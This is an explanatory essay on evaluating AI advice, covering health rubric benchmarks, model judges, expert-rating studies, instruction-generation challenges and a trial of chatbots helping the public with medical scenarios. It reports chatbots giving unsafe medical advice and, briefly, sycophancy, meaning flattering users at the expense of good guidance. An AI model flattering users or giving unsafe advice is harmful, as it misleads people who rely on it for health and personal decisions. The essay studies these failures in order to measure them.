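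These figures include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points. The correction can change how two models compare. On the original HealthBench, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 58.7 before the correction and Sol scored 55.6. Terra's answers were about 500 characters longer than Sol's, and both models scored 57.0 after the correction.

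OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists scores for other companies' models, with 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI created the test, ran it on the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to judge them, so an independent comparison would be useful. Small mistakes in running a test also matter when scores are this close. OpenAI first published 63.4 for Astra and raised it to 64.7 after correcting a misconfiguration, a change equal to about a third of Astra's lead over Sol.

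The rubrics themselves can also distort scores when one criterion bundles several requirements. For example, if a criterion gives 9 points for "at least one of" three warnings, an answer with a single warning gets all 9. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria into separate ones, which here would be worth 3 points each, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores on the affected HealthBench Professional conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. When they split criteria that required "all of" a list, scores on the affected conversations rose by 18.9 points, because an answer could now get credit for part of the list.

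The six models in their comparison stayed in the same order. A rubric score is therefore safer for choosing between models than for judging how good each one is. Dixit and Hosseini add that a bundle may be what the physician intended, since one warning is sometimes enough.

They also asked five models to look for gaps in the rubrics. For 89% of the HealthBench Professional conversations, most of the five judged that the rubric lacked a criterion the question called for. This figure is rough because no human expert checked it and the models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty.

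### Experts reading whole answers

Gaps in a rubric matter most when they concern safety. HealthBench penalizes unsafe advice only if a physician listed it in advance for that question. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves out most safety problems, because there are endless ways to give bad advice. In their study, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, GPT-4o was asked how to get playdough out of a child's ear and suggested gently shaking the child's head with the ear facing down. This could injure the child's neck or, in a baby, cause brain damage. A physician who reads the answer will notice the problem, but might not have thought to write a criterion for it beforehand.

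Draelos and colleagues collected 222 questions of the kind patients type into a search engine, covering internal medicine, women's health and children's health. In late 2024, they entered each question on the public websites of four chatbots, with no extra instructions, and got 888 answers. Fifteen physicians, who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer, marked each one as acceptable or problematic, labelled any problems and rated the answer out of five.

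The physicians found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. "Problematic" covers faults ranging from poor writing to outdated treatments. They rated an answer unsafe if some part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o, with Llama at 13.1%.

GPT-4o's average rating was significantly higher than Llama's, 3.75 against 3.38, although the two models gave unsafe answers about equally often. Someone comparing only the averages could wrongly conclude that GPT-4o was safer.

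The most common problem was that the chatbot did not ask for information it needed. When a parent asked what to do about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice, but babies under six months should not have water. The same advice would be harmless for an older child. A reference text or rubric works well here only if its writer has noticed that the question leaves out the child's age.

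Only one physician judged each question, so we can't tell from the study how often a colleague would have disagreed. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the percentages, because the same physician judged all four answers to a question, and a strict physician would have been strict with all four. Draelos and colleagues did not have physicians answer the questions for comparison. The chatbots, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are two years old, so the rates don't describe current assistants.

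"Unsafe" here is a prediction about what could happen. Draelos and colleagues list a worst possible outcome for many of the answers, including the death of an infant, but say it is not necessarily the most likely one. They also calculate that if 5% of answers were unsafe, 43 million medical questions from patients a month would lead to more than 2 million unsafe answers. This estimate assumes that real questions are as hard to answer safely as the 222 in the study. They also do not know how many people followed the answers.

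Outside medicine, it is less clear who the experts are. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human replies to people who wanted help with self-discipline. For each of 50 posts from a large Reddit forum, they collected the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Their raters were people who give advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and human resources staff. Kumar and colleagues call these raters experts but concede that the raters "may not technically be".

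The raters did not know where the replies came from. They scored each one on six statements, including whether it was likely to be effective and whether it seemed more concerned with pleasing the person than with giving objective guidance. They then ranked the four replies for overall effectiveness and again for long-run benefit. Both models ranked above the most popular human comment, and their lead was larger in the ranking for long-run benefit.

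The raters also scored GPT-4o higher than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of good advice. They found GPT-4o slightly more sycophantic.

The result on long-run benefit is only the raters' guess about the outcome. None of the people who wrote the posts reported back on whether they had become more disciplined. In a second study by the same team, revising some replies with the experts' guidance made them less sycophantic, but raters did not consistently prefer the revised versions. Raters' preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which advice helps.

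### A grader for harmful advice

Experts can't read every message an assistant sends. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was preparing a trial in which volunteers would discuss personal problems with GPT-4o, so it needed to check messages before people saw them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the model judge built for this.

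Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors wrote rubrics and graded about 6,700 pieces of AI advice on a scale from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Two experts graded each piece, and a third stepped in if their grades were more than one level apart.

The experts did not agree much. Luettgau and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by luck:

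κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts' kappas ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject. The researchers ignored the least consistent graders when setting the final grades. They then removed the pieces that were still disputed, which left 6,274, and trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the grades.

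On examples it had not seen, the model chose the correct level out of five 70% of the time. A second version, which only had to separate safe advice (levels 0 and 1) from harmful advice (levels 3 and 4), was right 96% of the time. The same model without the training scored 77%, and the much larger GPT-4o scored 93%. The training clearly worked, but the 96% applies to fairly clear cases, because the researchers had removed advice that experts could not agree on and left level 2, the middle of the scale, out of the second version's test.

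Even 96% is less impressive when harmful messages are rare. As an illustration, suppose an assistant sends 100,000 messages, 90 of them are harmful, and the grader is right 96% of the time on both harmful and safe messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Safe | 3,996 | 95,914 | 99,910 |
| Total | 4,082 | 95,918 | 100,000 |

Only 86 of the 4,082 flags are correct, or about 2%. The grader wrongly flags only 4% of safe messages, but there are so many safe messages that these errors far outnumber the harmful messages. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one safe message in 1,150. Accuracy is also a misleading measure, since a grader that never flagged anything would be right 99.91% of the time.

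The 90 harmful messages in the illustration match the share in AISI's trial, 0.09%. The equal error rates are an assumption, and the real grader may have flagged far fewer safe messages. Either way, people have to review the flags, as Luettgau and colleagues did after the trial. The grader is still useful, because reading about 4,000 messages is much easier than reading 100,000. But reviewing the flags will not find the four harmful messages the grader missed.

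### When model judges agree with experts

AISI's grader learned a narrow task from thousands of expert labels, whereas most model judges get only written instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges for health-related text. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, the judge and the experts gave the same verdict 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

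Some of that agreement is due to chance. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with experts 80% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. That implies about half of the verdicts would have matched by chance. Chance agreement is high when most answers deserve the same grade, as they do when nearly all of the advice is safe. Across ten studies that reported kappa, the median was 0.78.

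Model judges do best on narrow questions with explicit criteria. One judge checked 13,290 individual statements in summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89% of them. For mental health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective, another judge's agreement with experts was 73%. When GPT-4o graded counselling replies on five aspects of safety, its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the experts' scores. Advice about careers or relationships is probably closer to counselling than to hospital summaries.

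A good argument for rubrics is that they turn one vague question into several narrow ones. Dixit and Hosseini found that different models mostly agreed on whether an answer met a given criterion, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88. But the models could all be making the same mistake.

A model judge's agreement with experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1, the original judge for HealthBench, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. OpenAI ran that check itself, and matching doctors' agreement with each other is a high standard only if that agreement is high. The low kappas among AISI's experts show that experts don't always agree. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority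 only 51% of the time.

Model judges make systematic errors, so grading more answers will not average them out. Li and colleagues report that judges can favor longer answers, the first answer of a pair, or text from a related model. Judges may also give higher scores to fluent writing or a confident tone, and they sometimes report faults that aren't there. A judge can also miss an error because it shares a knowledge gap with the model that made the error. In one study of clinical summaries, some judges' scores tracked expert opinion less closely than BERTScore did.

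Plausible mistakes may be especially hard to catch. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.78, but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. This is worrying for safety advice because altered text is the kind a judge most needs to catch.

Researchers can reduce some of these biases by swapping the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote them, or combining judges from different companies. A panel of GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek agreed with experts 90% of the time on the adequacy and safety of lung cancer advice. Many of the studies used older models, most often GPT-4o, and newer judges may do better. A developer still needs to check the judge against experts on the same kind of advice, because doing well on hospital summaries is weak evidence that a judge will do well on counselling.

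### Asking dangerous questions safely

Grading the text has a great advantage over any trial with users because nobody has to receive the advice. Draelos and colleagues' HealthAdvice set included a question about what to do if a child is suicidal. Llama's answer included advice to ask the child directly about suicide, but not to go to the emergency department if the child was actively suicidal. The physicians could record the omission without any family depending on the answer.

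Researchers who work with real users have to avoid such cases or protect people from them. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how serious their participants' problems were, because doing so would have been ethically very difficult, and they screened every message for harm. A developer with a rubric and a model judge can test an assistant on thousands of emergencies, change it and rerun them all the next day.

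The questions can also be whole conversations. OpenAI tests its models on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance with simulated users who respond to what the assistant writes. The graders check every reply, not just the last one as in OpenAI's standard tests, so they can catch a dangerous message in a conversation that ends well. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates are not estimates of how often the models fail in everyday use.

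## Laboratory experiments with generated instructions

A rubric can check whether an answer contains a warning, but not whether a reader would notice it or know how to act on it. Experiments in which people follow generated instructions can show where readers go wrong.

### How much an instruction can leave out

A computer's plan for a task lists every action, and Young (1997), in *Less is more*, noted that even the simplest of these plans contains more detail than people normally give. A full plan for clearing a washing machine filter might include walking to the machine, crouching, opening the flap, putting a tray underneath, gripping the filter and turning it. Most people would just say "put a tray under the filter and unscrew it".

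Young (1996), in *Using Plan Reasoning in the Generation of Plan Descriptions*, based a rule for choosing what to leave out on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity. Under this maxim, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A program can follow it only if it can predict what the reader will work out alone. Young modelled the reader's reasoning as a search that starts with a partial plan, containing only the steps in the text, and adds steps until the plan is complete. The model accounts for the kinds of plan the reader prefers and how much reasoning she can manage.

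The program tries different descriptions and uses the model to predict the plan a reader would form from each. In the washing machine example, it can leave out "open the flap" because nobody can reach the filter without doing so. It has to mention the tray because a reader could easily complete the plan without it and end up with water all over the floor.

Young (1999), in *Cooperative Plan Identification*, compared these descriptions with ones produced by other methods. Reiter and Belz report that he tested four algorithms in all. He counted people's mistakes and measured the share of each task's goals they achieved. These measures can differ, since someone who opens the wrong drawer before the right one has made an error but may still finish the task. People did better on both measures with the concise descriptions chosen using the model of the reader than with the others.

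The right amount of detail also depends on the reader's experience. In *Playful versus serious instruction giving in a 3D game environment*, Boer Rookhuiszen and Theune (2009) describe trying out instructions on a few players. Single steps, such as "take one step forward", suited beginners but annoyed people who had played once or twice before. Combining several steps into one instruction made the experienced players faster, but the beginners could not cope. The final system therefore adjusted the level of detail to how quickly each player acted.

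### The first treasure hunt

Boer Rookhuiszen and Theune built that system for GIVE (Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments), a series of public competitions in which programs guided people through a treasure hunt. *Report on the First NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments*, by Byron, Koller and colleagues, describes the first round, which ran from November 2008 to February 2009. Anyone could download the game and play it at home. A server randomly assigned each player one of five systems and one of three virtual worlds, so keen players could not all choose the same system.

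The player had to find a trophy in a wall safe behind a picture. One button moved the picture, and a sequence of others opened the safe. Some buttons did nothing. Other buttons and one of the floor tiles set off an alarm that ended the game. The system had the whole map and tracked every move. The player could press a help button but could not ask questions.

Volunteers in 48 countries played 1,143 games. Afterwards they could fill in a questionnaire, which included an overall rating of the directions from 1 to 7. Four of the systems are named after their teams' universities or cities.

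| System | Games won | Average time in won games | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 73% | 175 seconds | 4.6 |
| Madrid | 71% | 175 seconds | 4.9 |
| Austin | 40% | 129 seconds | 4.9 |
| Twente | 35% | 207 seconds | 4.3 |
| Warm-Cold | 18% | 312 seconds | 3.6 |

Austin's rating was level with Madrid's, although Madrid's players won far more often. Austin gave players instructions for one simple action at a time. Its winners were the fastest and took the fewest steps, but the times exclude the 60% of games that its players did not win.

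Some of the detailed ratings did show a weakness in Austin. Of the five systems, players gave it the highest score for directions on where to walk (4.6 out of 5) and the lowest for making clear which object it meant (3.4). One of the worlds was a single room full of similar buttons, where a player needed descriptions like "the blue button on the left of another blue button". The overall rating did not reflect this problem, perhaps because players spent more of the game walking than choosing buttons.

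Even the best systems failed more than a quarter of the time, but directions written by people can fail that often too. In MacMahon (2007), 101 people followed directions that other people had written through virtual environments, and they reached and identified the destination in only about two-thirds of the trials. The worlds and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough.

### What the losers thought of their directions

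Twente's results show that ratings can be a poor measure of whether a text worked. Players who won with this system gave it an overall rating of 4.34, and players who lost gave it 4.26. Asked how effective the directions were at helping them complete the task, winners and losers both gave an average score of 3.64 out of 5.

The players who lost had good reason to complain, because a bug made the Twente system confuse left and right in some descriptions. In one of the three worlds, players could win only by ignoring the instructions, and nobody using Twente won there. If players were spread evenly over the worlds, Twente's success rate in the other two was about 52%, compared with 35% overall.

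Losers did give lower scores than winners for the clarity of the instructions, 3.46 against 4.06, and for how easily they could identify objects. So they noticed that something was unclear but did not rate the system as a whole lower for it. They may have blamed themselves, since each player saw only one set of directions and had nothing to compare it with. The comparison between winners and losers is rough, because only about 50 people answered each question about Twente, out of 214 games.

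The same team also entered Warm-Cold, which guided players to the next button only by telling them whether they were getting warmer or colder. Boer Rookhuiszen and Theune hoped players would enjoy working out the route themselves. They expected this system to do badly on success and speed, and it did. But players showed no more signs of enjoying it than the serious system. Both scored 3.1 for friendliness, and they scored 2.5 and 2.4 on whether people wanted to play again. Players abandoned about a quarter of the games with each system, after an average of just under four minutes.

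The playful instructions may still have been fun. The website had promised players a helper who would make solving the puzzle much faster, so vague hints probably seemed like bad help. The questionnaire also had few questions about enjoyment. Boer Rookhuiszen and Theune concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject their idea. The 18% success rate is a fair measure of how well Warm-Cold guided players, but weak evidence of how well it worked as a game.

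### Harder worlds and closer agreement

In the first round, players moved in fixed steps and turned by exactly 90 degrees, so a system could do well with instructions like "move three steps forward". The organisers removed this shortcut in the second round by letting players move freely, according to *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* by Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues. Between February and May 2010, the organisers collected 1,825 games with seven systems. Players used a scale from −100 to 100 to rate the statement that the system gave good directions.

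| System | Games won | Average time in won games | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy, NA | 47% | 344 seconds | 36 |
| Saarland | 40% | 467 seconds | 19 |
| Nancy, NM | 30% | 435 seconds | 18 |
| Madrid | 13% | 407 seconds | −12 |
| Heidelberg | 11% | 470 seconds | −18 |
| Dublin Institute of Technology | 9% | 888 seconds | −33 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 3% | 266 seconds | −25 |

Trinity College Dublin's system had the best time but the worst success rate, so a developer who looked only at speed would have chosen a system with which almost everyone failed. If the systems had roughly equal numbers of games, its time is based on only about eight players who won.

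This time, ranking the systems by rating gave the same order as ranking them by success rate, except that the bottom two were swapped. The large differences between systems probably helped, since a player can tell a system that mostly works from one that hardly works.

*Report on the Second Second Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Striegnitz, Denis and colleagues, 2011) describes the third round, which kept the same task and had eight systems. Two of the systems had both lower success rates and lower ratings than the rest. Players won between 58% and 70% of their games with the other six, with no significant differences between the systems, but the ratings ranged from −3 to 54. Either the players noticed real differences that didn't show in the success rates, or they were rating something other than success. With only 536 games in total, about 67 per system, the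 success rates could easily have failed to show a real difference of ten percentage points.

In another case that Reiter and Belz mention, people's judgments of whether descriptions of objects had adequate content correlated strongly with how accurately other people identified the objects. So ratings can predict performance, at least for comparing systems on a simple task. They are much weaker evidence that a particular reader got what they needed, as Twente's losing players show.

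Performance on one task also may not carry over to another. The best system won 73% of its games in the first round and 47% in the second, which changed how players moved and used more complicated worlds. Madrid's entries went from 71% to 13%. These may have been quite different programs, but a developer who relied on the first result would have greatly overestimated the second.

### Decisions from text in intensive care

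In the treasure hunt, the reader receives instructions. In two experiments in neonatal intensive care, staff received information about a baby and decided for themselves what to do, which is closer to how people use advice.

In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) recruited 40 nurses and doctors, eight from each of five levels of seniority. The participants decided what to do in medical scenarios shown on a computer, some with graphs of a baby's measurements over time and others with a summary that experts had written from the same kind of data. Staff preferred the graphs but made better decisions with the text, and Belz cited this experiment against relying on ratings. Familiarity may explain the preference, because staff saw similar graphs at work. A hospital that chose between the formats by asking its staff would have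 kept the graphs, even though they led to worse decisions in the experiment.

A later experiment added computer-generated text. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data*, a paper on the BabyTalk project, describes the program, BT-45, which summarises about 45 minutes of a baby's data. The data include continuous signals, such as heart rate, and events, such as a change in equipment settings or a dose of a drug. Staff chose actions after seeing graphs, an expert's text or BT-45's text. Portet, Gatt and colleagues (2009) report that staff made better decisions with the experts' texts than with the graphs, while their decisions with BT-45's texts were about as good as with the graphs.

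BT-45 therefore did as well as the display that staff already used, but not as well as the human writers. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, both kinds of text only summarised the important information in the graphs, without interpreting it clinically. This means the experts' advantage did not come from telling staff what was wrong with the baby.

In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues (2008) traced many of BT-45's problems to poor narrative. An accurate list of events can still leave the reader to work out how they fit together. When a baby's oxygen level falls and then recovers after a nurse adjusts the ventilator, a good writer makes clear that these events belong to one episode.

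The average also did not show a particular weakness. In lecture slides on the experiment, Reiter says that BT-45's texts did badly in scenarios where the right response was to take no action or to recognise a faulty sensor. A text that describes a sudden change may make a reader think something needs treating. Advice for the public can have the same effect, for example by listing so many possible causes of an ordinary headache that the reader goes to hospital. A test will miss this kind of error unless it includes cases where doing nothing is correct.

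### Which conditions hold for advice

The treasure hunt is a good test because the player and the experimenter share a goal, and the computer can detect whether the player has reached it. The result comes within minutes, and pressing the wrong button harms nobody. Advice on health, money, work and relationships rarely meets all of these conditions.

People giving and receiving health advice often have nearly the same goal. A pharmacist and a patient on a blood thinner, for example, both want to avoid a bleed. Likewise, anyone choosing between two loans that differ only in their interest rate wants the cheaper one. But whether to pay off a mortgage with savings depends on how much the owner would worry without the savings, and whether to take a promotion with more pay but fewer free evenings depends on how much the person values each.

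People who ask for relationship advice are often asking what their goal should be. If someone asks whether to leave their partner, an experimenter can't count either staying or leaving as success. The experimenter could measure the person's happiness a year later, but that would assume the happier choice was the right one. Someone who stayed to care for a sick partner might think staying was right even if leaving would have made them happier.

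A visible end state doesn't guarantee a fair test either. Researchers can record a bank balance almost as easily as a trophy, if participants agree to share it. But if an assistant told everyone to put their savings into the same company and the shares doubled, the balances would make reckless advice look excellent. Adding more participants wouldn't help, because they would all have had the same luck. When the advice is about work or relationships, researchers can't see much of the result, such as a manager's private opinion or an argument that never happened. They can ask people how things went, but then they are relying on ratings again.

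The intensive care experiments avoided this problem by comparing each decision with a list of correct decisions instead of measuring what happened to the babies. This would work for much urgent health advice, where experts agree that a patient should go to hospital tonight. It would work less well for advice about careers and relationships, because the experts who graded personal advice for the UK AI Security Institute often disagreed even about which advice was harmful.

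Researchers could evaluate some advice by measuring what the reader understands. Reiter and Belz describe a test of SkillSum, a program that wrote feedback for people who had taken a literacy assessment. They gave 200 people either SkillSum's reports or control texts and checked whether the reports made people's judgments of their own skills more accurate. A similar test could show whether a borrower knows the total cost of a loan, even if nobody can say whether they should take it.

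Delay matters most for advice about money and work. Winning players in the first two GIVE rounds took between two and fifteen minutes on average. A warning about a drug interaction might make a difference within days, and a request for a pay rise might get an answer in a month. A pension choice can take thirty years to show its results, and a career change can take several years. By then a redundancy, an illness or a friend's advice may have mattered more than anything the assistant wrote. Relationship advice can have both immediate and delayed effects if it settles tonight's argument but makes the next one more likely.

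The GIVE organisers could include Warm-Cold, an obviously poor guide, to check that their method would detect it, but it would be unethical to do the same with advice on chest pain. Even a system that researchers believe in needs precautions once its mistakes can reach patients. Hunter, Freer and colleagues tested BT-45's successor under supervision for two months on a ward in Edinburgh (*Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care*). To test financial advice, researchers can give participants a small sum to invest, but people may be more careless with £10 from a university than with their own savings. Advice about jobs and relationships is also risky to test, because a resignation is hard to take back and bad relationship advice can hurt a partner who never agreed to take part in the study.

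People also behave differently when their mistakes have no consequences. In the second GIVE round, most of the lost and abandoned games ended near the beginning. On average, players of all seven systems disagreed with the statement "I really wanted to find that trophy." Someone with a water leak in the kitchen would probably put up with confusing instructions for longer. Someone with chest pain might read the instructions more carefully, or be too frightened to finish them.

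## Scenario experiments with AI assistants

In a scenario experiment, participants read about a situation that is not their own and decide what to do. A healthy person can read about a severe headache, ask an AI assistant about it and choose between resting at home and going to hospital, and a wrong choice harms nobody. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in February. Participants with an assistant chose the right course of action no more often than those without one, and they were worse at saying what might be wrong with the patient. However, the same assistants nearly always named a relevant illness when given the whole scenario directly.

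### Ten patients and an answer key

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different assistant: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, and recruitment continued until every group had 600 responses.

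The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario described the symptoms, the patient's daily life and their medical history, including details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what was relevant. They then chose the care the patient needed (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance) and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

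Bean and colleagues scored participants against answers set by doctors. Three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of the five services, and their choice became the correct answer. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers combined the four lists and counted participants as right if they named at least one condition on the combined list.

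The answer key is a kind of reference, but it sets a standard for the decision instead of the wording. If the correct answer is the emergency department, a participant who chooses it gets full credit however the assistant phrased its advice. This avoids BLEU's problem with the safe answer about anti-inflammatory painkillers. But a participant with a good reason to prefer another service would be marked wrong, because nobody can do better than the doctors who wrote the key.

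Revising the scenarios until the doctors agreed makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the cases doctors find hard. Many real symptoms are ambiguous, and the study can't show how well assistants help with those. A plain accuracy score counts all errors equally, so staying at home with bleeding on the brain is scored the same as calling an ambulance for a cold. Bean and colleagues therefore reported separately whether people over- or underestimated the urgency. All four groups tended to underestimate it.

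The form of an answer can affect its score even when the answer key is good. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's health product without human users on 30 cases, each in two versions. Their answer key had four levels of urgency and was based on 85 citations from clinical guidelines. They reported that the product rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

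Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) challenged that figure in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They wrote 17 cases and gave them to five models from early 2026. The models were right 63.6% of the time when exam-style instructions required them to answer with a letter from A to D and discouraged clarifying questions. Accuracy rose to 70.1% when they received an ordinary patient's message and could answer freely.

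The difference was much larger for an asthma attack. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. These results call for caution because language models rather than clinicians judged the free-text answers in the main comparison, and both judges were among the models being tested. The results still suggest that Bean and colleagues may have underestimated their assistants, which also had to pick one of five options when tested alone.

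### How the right answer got lost

When GPT-4o received a whole scenario and the participants' question, it named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. It mentioned one in 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained one.

Part of the drop from 94.7% to 65.7% happened because the assistant didn't get all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of assistant and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

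The questions people asked may also have affected the result. Some participants asked mainly narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the assistant little reason to suggest anything else. Working alone, GPT-4o had to name every relevant condition, but someone who only wants to know whether to see a doctor may get a good answer without a diagnosis. GPT-4o therefore didn't necessarily fail in all the conversations outside the 65.7%.

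Participants also left out relevant conditions that the assistant had mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained one, so participants must have left it out in at least 31% of all cases. The three assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. The share was 38.7% for the conditions in participants' answers, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

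The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with assistants. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the control group's success rate was less than 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with assistants named a relevant condition, their odds were 1 to 2. The control group's odds would then be 1.76 to 2, a success rate of about 47%.

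The groups did not differ significantly in the course of action they chose. Overall, 43% of choices matched the key, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. With 600 responses per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of three or four percentage points, but it would probably have detected a large benefit.

On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off not using chatbots". The evidence for this comes from the question about conditions. The assistants had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right place to go for care. For most patients, that choice matters more than having the right diagnosis in mind, because a doctor can then make the diagnosis.

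People who had used GPT-4o, however, were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend AI assistants to friends and family for medical purposes, and they were about as confident in their decisions. A study that relied on such reports could have counted GPT-4o as a success. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), for example, had clinicians rate the conversations and asked users how prepared they felt, but did not score decisions against an answer key.

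### Exam questions and simulated patients

Recruiting 1,298 people is expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the results. They added these tests after registering their plan for the main study.

The first used MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios and scored each model on them. The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in 26 of 30 comparisons for the course of action and in all 30 for the conditions. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a higher exam score did not reliably mean better results with users. In several cases, a model scored above 80% in the exam while fewer than 20% of its users were right.

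An exam question states the facts in medical terms and includes the correct answer among the options. The model doesn't have to find out what the patient didn't mention, or explain anything to someone who has never heard of the illness, so most of the difficulties in the conversations couldn't arise. The small number of questions on some conditions may also have weakened the correlation. Only six concerned tinnitus, so a single question changed that score by 17 percentage points.

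In the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. It was instructed to assume it had no medical knowledge, to describe the symptoms in everyday language and to invent nothing. It then talked to one of the three assistants and answered the two questions itself. Each combination of assistant and scenario was run ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. The assistants alone had named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so the conversation caused some of the expected loss. But the simulated patients did much better than real people, and their results were too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either in all ten conversations or in none.

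The simulations also did not show which scenarios people would find difficult. For GPT-4o, in scenarios where simulated patients were ten points more accurate about the course of action, real users were only about three points more accurate. The relationship was no stronger for the other assistants, and there was none for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per assistant, but a developer could not have used the simulations to decide which illnesses needed more work.

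One reason is that a single model played every patient. Real users differ in what they notice, what they think is worth mentioning and how they react to a poor answer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, in which a user asks an AI agent to get something done. The simulated users objected less often when things went wrong. They also gave more information at the start, so a simulated patient like this would rarely forget to say where the pain was.

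*The Average Patient* (2026) found a similar lack of variety when language models filled in questionnaires as psychiatric patients. Among real people with high total scores, 9.9% of answers to the first eight questions were "not at all", because even someone who is very unwell may sleep or eat normally. GPT-4o-mini almost never gave that answer when it had only a one-line description of the patient. Its simulated patients scored 2.2 on a measure of diversity, compared with about 8 for real people. Showing the model five real people's answers raised its score only to 4.5.

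Simulated patients can still reveal obvious faults. If an assistant tells a cooperative patient with clear symptoms of a blood clot to stay at home, the developer can tell that something is wrong without testing it on 600 volunteers. A good result is much less informative because real patients are harder to help.

### Text, user or exchange

Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior authors, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which discusses the study, also concludes that models do not lack knowledge. This fits the results for naming conditions. It fits the results for choosing a course of action less well, because the assistants chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases even when given the whole scenario. Llama 3 chose correctly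 less than half the time.

Blaming the exchange between user and model also doesn't establish who should have acted differently. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of bleeding on the brain.

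The second participant left out a crucial fact but had no way of knowing it mattered. A doctor would have asked how the headache started. GPT-4o could also have asked, or told the participant that a sudden headache would need emergency care. Either the participant or GPT-4o could have prevented the mistake, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between them by percentage. But a developer can reasonably treat the mistake as a fault in the assistant, because the developer can change the assistant and can't retrain the public.

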